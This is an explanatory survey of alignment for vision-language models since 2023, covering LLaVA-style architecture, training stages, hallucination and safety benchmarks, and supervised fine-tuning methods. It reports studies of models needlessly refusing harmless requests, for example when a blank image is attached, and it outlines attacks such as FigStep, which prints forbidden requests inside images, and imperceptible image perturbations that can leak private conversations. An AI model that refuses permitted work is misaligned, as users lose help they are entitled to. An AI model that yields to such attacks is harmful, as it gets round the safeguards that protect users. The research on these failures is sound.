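# Alignment strategies for multimodal models since 2023, compared

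## Vision-language models and what alignment training is meant to fix

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. A user can give it a photograph, chart or screenshot with a question, and it writes an answer. Alignment training affects whether the answer is true to the picture, whether it does what the user asked, whether the model refuses to help with something dangerous, and whether an attacker can steer it with a doctored image. Researchers mostly use six strategies: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), direct preference optimization (DPO), AI feedback, safety fine-tuning and adversarial training.

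The word "alignment" has a second sense in this field. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses "modality alignment" to mean mapping images and text into one shared vector space, so that a picture of a dog ends up close to the word "dog". A model can do that well and still give harmful answers. Below, "alignment" on its own refers to behaviour.

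Most of the research concerns models that take images and text and answer in text. There is less work on other media. *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) described alignment for video, audio and sets of several images as still in its early stages. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists several collections of human preferences over generated images, but describes the equivalents for speech and audio as only emerging. Results from models that answer in text do not automatically carry over to image generation, because people judge a generated picture partly on its looks, a criterion that does not apply to answers about a photo.

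### From a photo to an answer

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a vision-language model into a vision encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins them. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, an open model in which this mechanism is a small network called the projector. One of the paper's test cases shows what each part does. The photo shows an open fridge with a box of strawberries and several yogurts, none known to be strawberry-flavored, and the question is whether the fridge contains strawberry-flavored yogurt.

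The vision encoder processes the photo first. In LLaVA-1.5, it takes the photo at 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches (*Don't Ask the LLM*, 2026), each 14 pixels wide. The encoder turns every patch into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through layers of self-attention, in which each vector picks up information from all the others. The vector for a patch of red pixels can then carry the information that the patch belongs to a strawberry and that the strawberry is in a box.

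The language model cannot use these vectors as they stand. It works on vectors of its own, one for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the encoder's vectors have a different length and a different meaning. The projector converts them. In the original LLaVA it is a single matrix $W$ that multiplies the encoder's output $Z_v$:

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), the LLaVA-1.5 paper, replaced the matrix with a two-layer network and got better results. In both designs, the output $H_v$ is a sequence of vectors with the same dimension as word vectors.

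The language model then receives one long sequence. The usual design, as *Do we Really Need Visual Instructions?* (2025) describes it, puts the visual vectors in front of the vectors for the words of the question. From there the model writes its answer one token at a time. If $X_v$ is the image, $X_q$ the question and $x_1, \dots, x_L$ the tokens of the answer $X_a$, the probability of the whole answer is

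$$p(X_a \mid X_v, X_q) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_\theta(x_i \mid X_v, X_q, x_{<i})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the numbers that training adjusts and $x_{<i}$ for the part of the answer already written.

The original LLaVA answered yes. Liu and colleagues suggested that the model at times perceives an image as a "bag of patches", detecting the strawberries and the yogurt but losing the relation between them. The LLaVA-1.5 paper gives a more mundane explanation. The first LLaVA tended to answer yes to any yes/no question because its training data contained few of them. One photo isn't enough to distinguish between the two explanations, but the second is possible because the formula allows the probabilities to depend on the image without requiring them to depend on it much. If the wording of a question makes an answer likely enough, the model can produce that answer while hardly using the image.

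An and colleagues call this design, with its separate vision encoder, the dominant approach among models that take images and answer in text. The main alternative, "early fusion", has no separate encoder and puts images and words into one shared space from the start of training. LLaVA's training never changes the encoder, while many newer models with an encoder train it along with the rest. This matters for alignment because, with a fixed encoder, later training can change what the language model does with the 576 vectors but cannot bring back a detail that the encoder failed to record.

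### The order of training

Training usually starts from an existing encoder and language model, and the first step is to match images to text. For LLaVA, Liu and colleagues took 595,000 captioned images, paired each with a request for a brief description, and used the caption as the correct answer. They trained only the projector and kept the encoder and language model fixed. At this stage, the fridge photo would come with a caption such as "an open refrigerator full of food".

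Instruction tuning comes next. The examples are now questions and requests with full answers, and training raises the probability of those answers under the formula above. The fridge photo, for instance, would be paired with the yogurt question and a correct reply. LLaVA used 158,000 such examples and updated both the projector and the language model. On a test of 90 questions about 30 photos, the model scored 21.5 without this stage and 85.1 with it, where 100 means matching a text-only GPT-4 that was given written descriptions of the photos. The stage clearly matters a great deal, but the gap is somewhat inflated because GPT-4 did the scoring and the same procedure generated both the training data and the test questions.

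Preference or safety training comes last. The fridge photo might come with two answers, "Yes, there is" and "No, I can see strawberries and yogurt, but no strawberry yogurt", with the second marked as better. Researchers call this a preference pair. Unlike a single good answer, it includes an example of what to avoid. In early 2025, Yu and colleagues wrote that most multimodal models still stopped after instruction tuning. A little over a year later, An and colleagues treated reinforcement learning as a regular stage of training, sometimes followed by another.

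2023 is a natural starting point because both later stages reached vision-language models that year. In April, Liu and colleagues presented LLaVA as the first attempt at instruction tuning with images. In September, *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) presented LLaVA-RLHF as the first large multimodal model trained with RLHF, and Yu and colleagues agree in their survey. Before then, RLHF had already changed text-only models, and researchers had used adversarial training on image classifiers for years.

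### Four faults

**Hallucination** is a statement about an image that the image does not support, like the yes to the yogurt question. Sun and colleagues showed models a parked motorcycle with nobody on it and asked for the rider's gender. LLaVA answered that the rider was a woman, and a version with additional supervised training said a man. Li and colleagues trace such errors to several places in the model. A low-resolution input can hide a small object, and a poor mapping between image and text can attach a visual feature to the wrong concept. Where visual information is missing, the model tends to fill the gap with whatever its earlier training makes likely. Li and colleagues class hallucination as mainly a reliability problem because it can happen without an attacker.

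An answer can also be accurate but unhelpful. Given an odd photo and the request "Is this unusual? Please explain in detail", the model InstructBLIP replied only "yes". Liu and colleagues attribute this to its training, which mixed in many questions with one-word answers, did not clearly mark when a short answer was wanted, and left the language model itself unchanged. Another 2023 model, BLIP-2, described the image instead of answering the question. Asked what was unusual about a photo of a man ironing clothes on the back of a taxi, it wrote that a man was sitting on the back of a yellow cab. Training a model to be more helpful can make hallucination worse. Sun and colleagues observed that RLHF tends to make answers longer, and that longer answers tend to contain more hallucinations.

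The remaining two faults usually involve someone who wants the model to misbehave. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets the harmful answer anyway. Vision-language models inherit the weaknesses of the language model inside them, as Li and colleagues point out, and images give attackers another way to exploit them. One attack they describe, FigStep, rewords a forbidden request and prints it inside a picture, so that the typed text looks harmless. This probably works because the language model learned to refuse from typed requests, and the same words arriving as image vectors do not trigger the refusal. **Compliance with harmful requests** can also result from combining a picture and text that are each harmless alone.

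**Failure on manipulated images** is different because the picture looks normal. The attacker uses an optimization procedure to find pixel changes that are too small for a person to notice but that shift the encoder's vectors. The error then passes through the projector into the language model, which might describe the fridge as something else. The attacks that Li and colleagues collect include images that make a model output text of the attacker's choosing, prolong its answer, or, when it is acting as an agent, leak private conversations.

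These last two faults overlap, since an attacker can also optimize the invisible changes to make the model comply with harmful requests. They still need separate tests, because the words in a FigStep picture are visible and there is no particular reason to expect that training against invisible noise would stop it.

### Why the six labels overlap

The names of the six strategies do not belong to one scale. Four of them name ways of training:

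- SFT trains the model to reproduce chosen answers.
- RLHF first trains a reward model, which learns from preference pairs to give answers a score, and then trains the vision-language model to write answers that score highly.
- DPO learns from the same kind of pairs without a separate reward model.
- Adversarial training creates manipulated images during training and teaches the model to answer correctly in spite of them.

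"AI feedback" refers to the source of the labels (another model instead of people), while "safety fine-tuning" refers to the purpose of the training. A team that wants a safer model still has to choose a training method and a source of labels, so one project can belong in several rows of a comparison table.

Four of the projects whose datasets Yu and colleagues tabulate differ far more in the source of their labels than in their method, since all four trained with DPO or a variant of it. People corrected the 1,400 examples in RLHF-V, and GPT-4 judged the 80,000 in VLFeedback. The image-text model CLIP scored the 750,000 in CLIP-DPO, and LLaVA-1.5 rated its own answers for the 17,000 in SIMA. AdPO, also in the survey, combines adversarial training with DPO by building its preference pairs from clean and manipulated versions of an image. VLGuard collects harmful multimodal content and fine-tunes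 on it for safety.

Project names don't reliably indicate the training method. RLHF-V and MM-RLHF both have RLHF in their names, but Yu and colleagues give a form of DPO as the loss function for each. Comparing DPO with AI feedback is also not meaningful, because DPO is a training method and AI feedback is a source of labels. Meaningful comparisons would be between human and AI labels when both are used with DPO, or between DPO and RLHF on the same labels.

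### Three costs

Every strategy has a price in labels, in computation and in other abilities of the model.

Labels are the demonstrations, comparisons or corrections that the model learns from. Sun and colleagues paid $3,000 for 10,000 human comparisons, or 30 cents each. That is cheap, but their workers only had to choose between two answers, which takes less effort than finding and rewriting each false phrase. Yu and colleagues judge that human labels have the best quality but are expensive and somewhat subjective, while labels from models are cheap to produce in bulk but often worse.

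LLaVA-1.5 is a useful baseline for comparing how much computation alignment strategies require. Liu and colleagues report about 6 hours to match images to text and about 20 hours of instruction tuning on eight A100 processors, or roughly 200 processor-hours in total. It was a small research model from 2023, so the figure is less useful for estimating how much computation training takes today. The strategies add very different amounts of computation to this baseline. RLHF as Sun and colleagues used it keeps four models in memory at once, and adversarial training has to compute an attack on an image before the model can learn from it.

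Loss of other abilities is the hardest side effect to notice, because a team finds it only by testing behavior it was not trying to change. A model may start to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones (over-refusal), or its score on ordinary inputs (clean performance) may drop. An and colleagues describe a "see-saw" in which separate rounds of reinforcement learning for mathematics, code, safety and so on each improve one ability and damage others. Yu and colleagues cite MM-RLHF, which improved safety and general ability together, as evidence against a strict trade-off. But MM-RLHF mixed its safety examples with a large amount of general data, so its result is weak evidence about training on safety examples alone.

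## How alignment results are measured

Each of the four faults has its own tests, and so does over-refusal. Most of these tests produce a count, and a model can improve many of the counts without becoming more truthful or safer.

### Objects that are not in the picture

CHAIR is a count from image captioning. A model describes an image, and a program compares the objects in the description with the objects that people have labelled in the image. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, give its two forms:

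$$\text{CHAIR}_I = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_S = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

Suppose a caption for an image of a kitchen mentions a table, a chair, a cup and a laptop, but the image contains no laptop. $\text{CHAIR}_I$ is then 1/4, or 25%, and $\text{CHAIR}_S$ counts the whole caption as faulty.

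A model can lower both numbers by writing less. InstructBLIP had a $\text{CHAIR}_I$ of 2.6%, but its captions averaged only 8.5 words. When the prompt asked for a "brief description" instead of a "short caption", LLaVA's captions grew from 64 words to 91 and its $\text{CHAIR}_I$ rose from 10.5% to 18.8%. AMBER, another benchmark from 2023, therefore also measures coverage, the share of the objects in the image that the description mentions.

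Li, Du and colleagues proposed POPE as a more stable test made up of yes/no questions, such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The correct answer is yes for half of them. The usual version has six questions about each of 500 photos from MSCOCO, a collection with labels for 80 types of object. The absent objects can be random, common, or "adversarial", meaning that they often appear alongside what is in the photo. Adversarial objects are the hardest, because a model that has learned that keyboards and computer mice often appear together may answer yes when only one is present. InstructBLIP scored 89.3 with random objects and 78.5 with adversarial ones.

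Those scores are F1 scores, which combine precision $P$ (the share of the model's yes answers that are correct) with recall $R$ (the share of the objects really present that it says yes to):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

On POPE, a model that ignores the image and always answers yes has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, which gives an F1 of 66.7. LLaVA, one of the five models in the 2023 paper, answered yes almost every time and scored only slightly higher, between 67 and 69. Rewording the question hardly changed LLaVA's POPE score, while rewording the caption request changed CHAIR a lot. This is weaker evidence of POPE's stability than it seems, because LLaVA's near-constant yes answers left its score little room to move.

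Neither test catches a wrong color or a false claim about how two objects relate. MMHal-Bench, which Sun and colleagues published with LLaVA-RLHF, tests for such errors with 96 open-ended questions. GPT-4 compares each answer with a reference answer and rates it from 0 to 6, and a rating below 3 counts as a hallucination. With so few questions, a single answer changes the hallucination rate by about one percentage point. The result also depends on how reliably GPT-4 judges the answers.

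### Harmful answers and needless refusals

Safety tests mostly report the attack success rate:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{harmful answers}}{\text{harmful requests}}$$

If a model gives 30 harmful answers to 200 harmful requests, its harmful-answer rate is 15%. Some papers report the safety rate instead, which here would be 85%. MM-SafetyBench, from 2023, has 1,680 text-image pairs in 13 scenarios. Each image either depicts the subject of the request or shows words from it, and a judge model decides whether each answer is harmful.

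Other tests look for harm that arises only when text and image are combined. SIUO consists of about 170 handmade cases in which the text and the image are each safe but a straightforward answer would be unsafe. Multimodal Situational Safety, or MSSBench, pairs the same harmless request with a safe scene and an unsafe one. For example, a request for running tips is fine with a photo of a track but risky with a photo of a cliff edge. VLSU also includes items in which the image is harmless but its meaning combined with the text is harmful.

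A model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score on most of these tests, so they need a counterpart:

$$\text{over-refusal rate} = \frac{\text{harmless requests refused}}{\text{harmless requests}}$$

MOSSBench measures over-refusal with harmless requests that come with images, while OR-Bench uses text-only requests that sound toxic but are not. The measured rate depends heavily on the test. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B refused none of 300 harmless requests derived from VLSU but 15.3% of those in MOSSBench. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 51% to 54% for the same model on 100 difficult OR-Bench requests without an image. The two papers used different judges, but the rates probably differ mainly because the requests in some tests sound more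 harmful than those in others.

### Answers about manipulated images

For manipulated images, researchers usually run an ordinary test twice, once on the clean images and once after an attack has altered them. For captions, the usual score is CIDEr. It compares short word sequences in the model's caption with those in several captions written by people, and gives more weight to sequences that are rare across the whole collection. For sequences of $n$ words,

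$$\text{CIDEr}_n(c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{g_n(c)\cdot g_n(s_j)}{\lVert g_n(c)\rVert\,\lVert g_n(s_j)\rVert}$$

where $c$ is the model's caption, $s_1,\dots,s_m$ are the human captions and $g_n$ is a list of weighted counts. The final score averages this over sequences of one to four words. "Yogurt" is rarer than "a photo of", so naming the yogurt earns more. Papers usually scale the result in such a way that good captions can score above 100.

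For questions, the standard accuracy measure compares the model's answer with answers from ten people, and gives full credit if at least three of them wrote the same thing:

$$\text{accuracy} = \min\left(\frac{\text{people who gave this answer}}{3},\ 1\right)$$

If an attack lowers a model's accuracy from 75% to 20%, and lowers a defended version's accuracy from 70% to 50%, the defense has reduced accuracy on clean inputs by 5 points and raised accuracy under attack by 30. The 30-point gain holds only for the attack that the researchers used, and a weak attack makes any model look robust. CIDEr, which scores captions by their similarity to reference captions, also penalizes correct captions that use unusual words.

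### Passing a safety test without looking

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *VLSBench* that many safety tests for vision-language models hardly test vision, because the text already reveals what is dangerous in the picture. They call this problem visual leakage. In one test item, the image shows a gambling scene and the typed question mentions an "online gambling site", so a model can refuse without seeing the image.

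To measure how often an item's harm depends on its image, the safety classifier Llama Guard judged the items of four test sets both with the image and from the text alone. On SafeBench, the test set from the FigStep paper, it flagged 54.8% of the items as harmful with the image, and 54.4% both with the image and from the text alone. The share flagged only with the image was below one percentage point on all four sets, but rose to as much as five points with GPT-4o as the judge. The true share could be larger still, because Llama Guard did not flag 45% of SafeBench at all and may have missed items whose harm depends on the image.

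The training experiment in the VLSBench paper is more convincing. LLaVA-1.5-7B was fine-tuned on 3,000 text-only examples, including 2,000 harmful requests with safe replies. It was then compared with versions that had learned safety from images and text together, first on SafeBench and then on the paper's own test, VLSBench, which was designed to avoid leakage.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Safe answers, SafeBench | Safe answers, VLSBench |
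|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 50.6% | 6.6% |
| SFT on text only | 96.4% | 14.0% |
| SFT on images and text | 99.2% | 21.3% |
| DPO on images and text | 96.6% | 27.0% |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) on images and text | 96.4% | 35.5% |

On SafeBench, text-only training did as well as DPO and reinforcement learning with images, so a high score there is no evidence that a model has learned to recognize danger in a picture. On MM-SafetyBench, training with images did better than text-only training. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the wording of the benchmark's requests rather than to less leakage. Many of the requests contain the phrase "the image shows", which never occurred in the text-only training data.

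VLSBench has 2,241 pairs of pictures and questions. GPT-4o and another model wrote harmful questions about dangerous objects and scenes, and GPT-4o then reworded them to sound harmless. The pictures came from an image generator or an existing photo collection. GPT-4o and then the researchers removed pairs that were not harmful or whose picture and question did not match. In one pair, the picture shows drugs and syringes and the question is about getting "fast results with this equipment". A refusal or an answer with a proper warning counts as safe. GPT-4o responded safely to 21.4% of the items and Gemini 1.5 Pro to 49.8%, though both models date from 2024.

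VLSBench makes the shortcut harder but doesn't remove it. For Qwen2-VL-7B, text-only training raised the safety rate from 13.8% to 67.4%, most of the way to the 78.4% it reached with images. On a sample of 200 items, the model also scored higher without the image (29.5%) than with it (16%). The judge may have counted some answers as refusals when the model was only declining to discuss a picture it could not see.

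### Refusals that depend on a blank image

Visual leakage concerns what the image adds to a request. In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested an image that adds nothing, by sending models each request with and without the same blank white image. They used no safety filter of their own, and an AI judge labelled the refusals. Each figure below is based on 100 requests, and the arrow shows the change from no image to the blank image.

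| Model | Neutral requests refused | Borderline but harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% → 2% | 12% → 63% | 18% → 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% → 2% | 12% → 46% | 6% → 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% → 14% | 11% → 34% | 11% → 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% → 2% | 16% → 13% | 14% → 13% |

The first 100 borderline requests all concerned deception or harassment, so the researchers repeated the test on the three affected models with 300 requests across ten topics. The increases were slightly larger, at 52, 36 and 35 points.

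Refusal rates vary with which uninformative image is attached. Some extra caution would be reasonable if people attach images more often to risky requests, but that would not justify treating one uninformative image differently from another. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a black picture produced 22 points more refusals than a white one of the same size. A picture of an irrelevant caption about a mountain landscape produced 28 points more than a blank one of the same size on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 1 point more on GPT-4o mini. On Qwen3-VL-8B, enlarging the blank picture from 256 to 1,536 pixels per side added 16 points. Adding the same number of tokens in filler text did not raise refusals, so input length does not explain the increase.

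Telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 to ignore the image reduced the increase in refusals only slightly, from 54 to 42 points. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the blank picture had not changed the refusal rate, the instruction raised refusals from 15% to 47%. A similar message with no image also raised them, from 14% to 39%.

The effect differs just as much among open models that the researchers ran themselves. Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 51% to 83%, which rules out a company's hidden filter as the only cause. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did not change, and Pixtral-12B's rate of harmful answers rose from 48% to 81%. The study did not test ordinary photographs. The researchers picked Qwen3-VL-8B for closer study because it showed a large effect in a scan of five models, though they did find the effect on it in three separate runs.

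A refusal rate from a text-only test does not apply to requests with images. Even when two tests both use images, part of the difference in their refusal rates may come from the size or color of the images. A control with blank images would be an easy way to check this.

Zhang and colleagues also work out what the extra caution would have to be worth. If a share $\pi$ of requests is harmful, the blank image pays for itself only if one harmful answer is at least $k^\star$ times as bad as one needless refusal:

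$$k^\star = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{\text{increase in needless refusals}}{\text{decrease in harmful answers}}$$

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $\pi = 1\%$, this gives $99 \times 51/18 \approx 280$. That figure applies only if all harmless requests are borderline. Most real requests are presumably closer to the neutral set, where Claude's refusals did not increase, so the true threshold is probably much lower.

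### Tests that have run out of room

POPE no longer separates good models well. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) tested 17 open models released up to early 2025, all of which had an average F1 between 85.7 and 90.1. Label errors are common enough to hide differences this small. Two people rechecked the photos and found that 9.3% of the questions with "yes" as the official answer named an object that was not there, and another 13.8% were debatable, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. With corrected labels, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth. The correction did not make the test much harder, though, and many models still got over 90% of both the present and the absent objects right.

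Researchers still use POPE. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes an extended version with 27,000 questions over three image collections, while *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still relies on the 3,000 questions about common objects. A gain of one or two points on POPE is weak evidence that a strategy reduces hallucination.

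In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) also consider AMBER's questions about object presence to be saturated. They searched a collection of billions of web images for photos in which a model reports an object that an object detector does not find. They collected more than 950,000 such images for three models and 380 types of object. One model reported a leopard in pictures of beads. They used the results to build DASH-B, which has the same kind of questions as POPE but harder images. Because the search targets failures, the error rate on these images is a poor estimate of how often a model hallucinates in everyday use.

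The safety tests SafeBench, VLSafe and JailbreakV leave little room to measure further improvement. Qwen2-VL-7B already gave safe answers to 87% of SafeBench prompts before Hu and colleagues trained it further. After they fine-tuned it on images and text, it gave safe answers to at least 99% of the prompts in each of the three tests.

Current models still perform differently on tests of the combined meaning of an image and its text. On 659 requests that Shayegani and colleagues adapted from VLSU in October 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 93.6%, while three of the five models tested refused fewer than 60%. Some of the adapted requests also have a leakage problem, because the text alone reveals the harm. For example, a model can refuse a request about where in a room someone could "shoot up" without staff noticing, even if it can't see the room.

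In the same study, safety scores depended heavily on the form of the answer. Average refusal fell from 62.9% to 19.4% when models were asked to mark a point or a box on the image instead of writing an answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate fell to 74.1% and Gemini 3.5 Flash's to 7.7%. Gemini 3.5 Flash was also the judge, which is not ideal. A box around a clearly irrelevant object counted as a refusal, so the real drop may be larger. This matters most for agents and robots, which might click on or move toward whatever the box contains.

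## Supervised fine-tuning on chosen answers

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each training example consists of an image, a question and one answer that a person or another model has chosen as correct. LLaVA became a usable assistant through instruction tuning, which was a form of SFT. SFT becomes an alignment strategy when researchers pick the examples to target a particular fault.

### The loss

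Training minimizes the negative log-probability of each token in the chosen answer, given the image, the question and the earlier part of the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid X_v, X_q, x_{<i})$$

*PerturboLLaVA* (2025) gives the example of a green banana, which models tend to call yellow because ripe bananas usually are. Suppose the chosen caption is "a green banana" and the model assigns these made-up probabilities to its words:

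| Word | Probability before training | Loss | Probability after training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| green | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| banana | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Total | | 2.63 | | 1.02 |

Most of the initial loss comes from "green", so training on this example mainly raises the probability of that word.

The loss depends only on the probabilities of the chosen words. If "green" has a probability of 0.10 before training, its loss is 2.30, whether the other 0.90 is almost entirely on "yellow", which is false, or on "small" and "single", which might be true. Training makes "yellow" less likely only because the probabilities have to add up to 1, and a correct alternative such as "unripe" becomes less likely for the same reason.

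A model can also get a low loss without using the image. Suppose nine out of ten bananas in the training photos are yellow and the rest are green. A model that always gives "yellow" a probability of 0.9 and "green" 0.1 has an average loss of about 0.33 on the color word, compared with 2.30 for guessing evenly among ten colors. Learning how often each word appears therefore removes about 86% of the loss, and using the image can reduce only the remaining 14%.

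Several newer methods also use wrong answers in training. HALVA trains on pairs of faithful and hallucinated answers and applies a contrastive loss to the phrases that differ, according to *DreamRealm* (2026), which still calls hallucination a central challenge. The survey by Yu and colleagues reports that HA-DPO adds the SFT loss to the DPO loss. Researchers who use only SFT have to solve the problem of hallucination through the training data.

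### Questions about things that are not there

One way is to put a false statement in the question, so that the chosen answer rejects it. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) does this with LRV-Instruction, a set of 400,000 instructions covering 16 kinds of task. Some are ordinary requests. The negative ones mention an object or activity absent from the image, assign the wrong attribute to an object in the image, or misstate a fact such as a name or date.

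GPT-4 wrote the instructions and answers without seeing the images. For most of them, it used the captions and positions of image regions in Visual Genome, a photo collection that typically has 21 such regions per image. The researchers limited answers to 30 words because longer ones tended to include things that were not in the picture.

They fine-tuned two models, MiniGPT4-7B and mPLUG-Owl-7B. On POPE's questions about random absent objects, mPLUG-Owl's F1 score rose from 68 to 88 and its accuracy from 52% to 86%. The original model had almost always answered yes. On questions about adversarial objects, which are more plausible, accuracy rose only from 60% to 65%. The model had probably learned to reject implausible objects more than to examine the image carefully.

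The balance of positive and negative instructions in the training data matters a lot. With equal numbers of each, the fine-tuned model got 92% of the positive test instructions right. When all the training instructions were negative, it got only 10% right, presumably because it had learned to answer "no" to almost everything.

*Prescribing the Right Remedy* (2024) also considers the negative examples a key reason why LRV-Instruction works, but finds that hallucinations are specific to each model. A fixed set of negative questions will therefore miss some of a given model's errors.

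### Misleading text before the question

PerturboLLaVA leaves the questions and answers alone and changes what comes before them. GPT-4o looked at the image, question and answer of 160,000 items from LLaVA-1.5's training data and wrote a plausible but misleading text for each. For the green banana, this might be a remark that bananas turn yellow as they ripen. If $X_p$ is the misleading text, the loss becomes

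$$-\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid X_v, X_p, X_q, x_{<i})$$

The sum covers only the answer, so the model does not learn to write the misleading text. A model that relies on language habits might now give "green" a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.10, which raises the loss on that word from 2.30 to 3.91. To lower the loss, the model has to give the image more weight than the text.

The researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B from the same starting point with and without these texts. In the main version, a varying hint warned the model that the text was misleading. They also tried leaving out the warning, and using random text unrelated to the image.

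| Text added in training | Precision | Recall | $\text{CHAIR}_S$ (lower is better) | Caption length (LLaVA-1.5 = 100) | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (LLaVA-1.5) | 53.3 | 45.8 | 54.2 | 100 | 67.3 |
| Misleading, with warning | 59.5 | 46.5 | 36.1 | 89 | 68.9 |
| Misleading, no warning | 59.7 | 46.1 | 32.3 | 78 | 66.5 |
| Random, with warning | 57.1 | 45.6 | 52.4 | 99 | 67.4 |

Precision and recall come from HalFscore, the paper's own test on 1,000 photos with detailed human captions. GPT-4o splits each caption into small claims. Precision is the share of the model's claims that match the human caption, and recall is the share of the human caption's claims that the model includes. MMBench tests general ability.

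Part of the drop in $\text{CHAIR}_S$ could come from shorter captions, but recall rose slightly, so the model was not simply leaving things out. Random text produced more than half of the gain in precision but hardly changed $\text{CHAIR}_S$, which suggests that the reduction in invented objects depends on the misleading content. Without the warning, $\text{CHAIR}_S$ fell further, but captions became even shorter and the MMBench score dropped below the original model's.

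Correct details can lower a model's HalFscore. In the paper's worked example, GPT-4o counts a child's pink jacket as a hallucination because the human caption doesn't mention it. The method's value for current models is also uncertain. PerturboLLaVA's combined HalFscore was 52.2, up from 49.2, but Qwen2-VL-7B, a newer model of about the same size, scored 54.9 without the method.

### Open-ended answers that people prefer

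In *OmniAlign-V* (2025), Zhao, Ding and colleagues target unhelpful answers instead of hallucination. They argue that most training data consist of simple questions with short factual answers, which is not how people talk to an assistant. An older dataset might include a question about the death rate from respiratory disease among people over 70. The OmniAlign-V version is about how that rate compares with those of other age groups and what this might suggest.

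The dataset has 205,000 items, mostly written by GPT-4o. They include questions that need background knowledge or inference, creative writing tasks, requests with constraints such as a word limit, and questions about charts, diagrams and posters. GPT-4o often misread the charts, so the researchers merged its explanations with more accurate readings from open models, and human experts reviewed the result.

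Zhao and colleagues removed the text-only examples from the 778,000 normally used for LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, and added OmniAlign-V. They tested the models on MM-AlignBench, their own set of 252 open-ended questions, where GPT-4o compares each answer with one from Claude 3 Sonnet. The share of comparisons won rose from 20.6% to 57.1% for a version built on the language model InternLM2.5-7B, and from 26.6% to 62.3% for one built on Qwen2.5-32B.

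These gains probably overstate the improvement. GPT-4o wrote most of the training answers, drafted the test questions and judged the results, so a model that learns GPT-4o's style has an advantage. On WildVision, a test by other researchers, the 7B version improved only from 23.4% to 29.6%, and the 32B version from 25.2% to 40.2%. The 7B model kept its general ability, gaining 2.7 points on MMMU, a test of college-level questions, and losing 0.2 on MMBench.

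The kind of example mattered more than the number. The researchers added the parts of the dataset one after another:

| Training data for the 7B model | Items added | MM-AlignBench win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT data | – | 20.6% |
| + knowledge, inference and image details | 111,000 | 23.4% |
| + requests with constraints | 38,000 | 36.5% |
| + creative tasks | 10,000 | 43.7% |
| + charts, diagrams and posters | 42,000 | 57.1% |

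More than half of the items produced less than a tenth of the gain, though the order may have affected how much each part contributed.

### Learning to guess

A chosen answer can be perfectly accurate and still teach a model to hallucinate. This happens when the answer contains details that the model cannot see. Suppose a stronger model writes captions for photos of desks, and 60% of them mention a computer mouse. If the weaker model's encoder cannot pick up something so small, desks with and without a mouse give its language model practically the same vectors. With $p$ as the probability that it mentions a mouse, its average loss on this point is

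$$-\left[0.6\log p + 0.4\log(1-p)\right]$$

The minimum is at $p = 0.6$. Training therefore pushes the model to mention a mouse with 60% probability for any desk, including empty ones. If the model always writes the most likely continuation, it will mention a mouse every time. Leaving the mouse out would be better, but the loss doesn't reward that when the chosen caption includes one.

In the 2023 LLaVA-1.5 paper, Liu and colleagues found that hallucination fell significantly when they raised the input resolution to 448 by 448 pixels. They suspected that a model learns to hallucinate when too much of its training data describes details it cannot see. A few errors in the data seemed to matter less.

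Similar evidence comes from text-only models. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) varied the answers to fine-tuning questions that lay beyond the model's knowledge. The model's wrong answers to other unfamiliar questions then resembled the answers in those examples. Training the model to answer "I don't know" to the unfamiliar examples can therefore make it give that answer more often when it lacks the knowledge to respond correctly.

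Answers in a style or format the model would not have used itself are fine if the image supports their content. But a stronger model's answers tend to differ in visible detail as well as style. LRV-Instruction's 30-word limit reduces this risk, and PerturboLLaVA largely avoids adding to it by keeping the original answers. OmniAlign-V, by contrast, includes 35,000 questions about image details with answers from GPT-4o.

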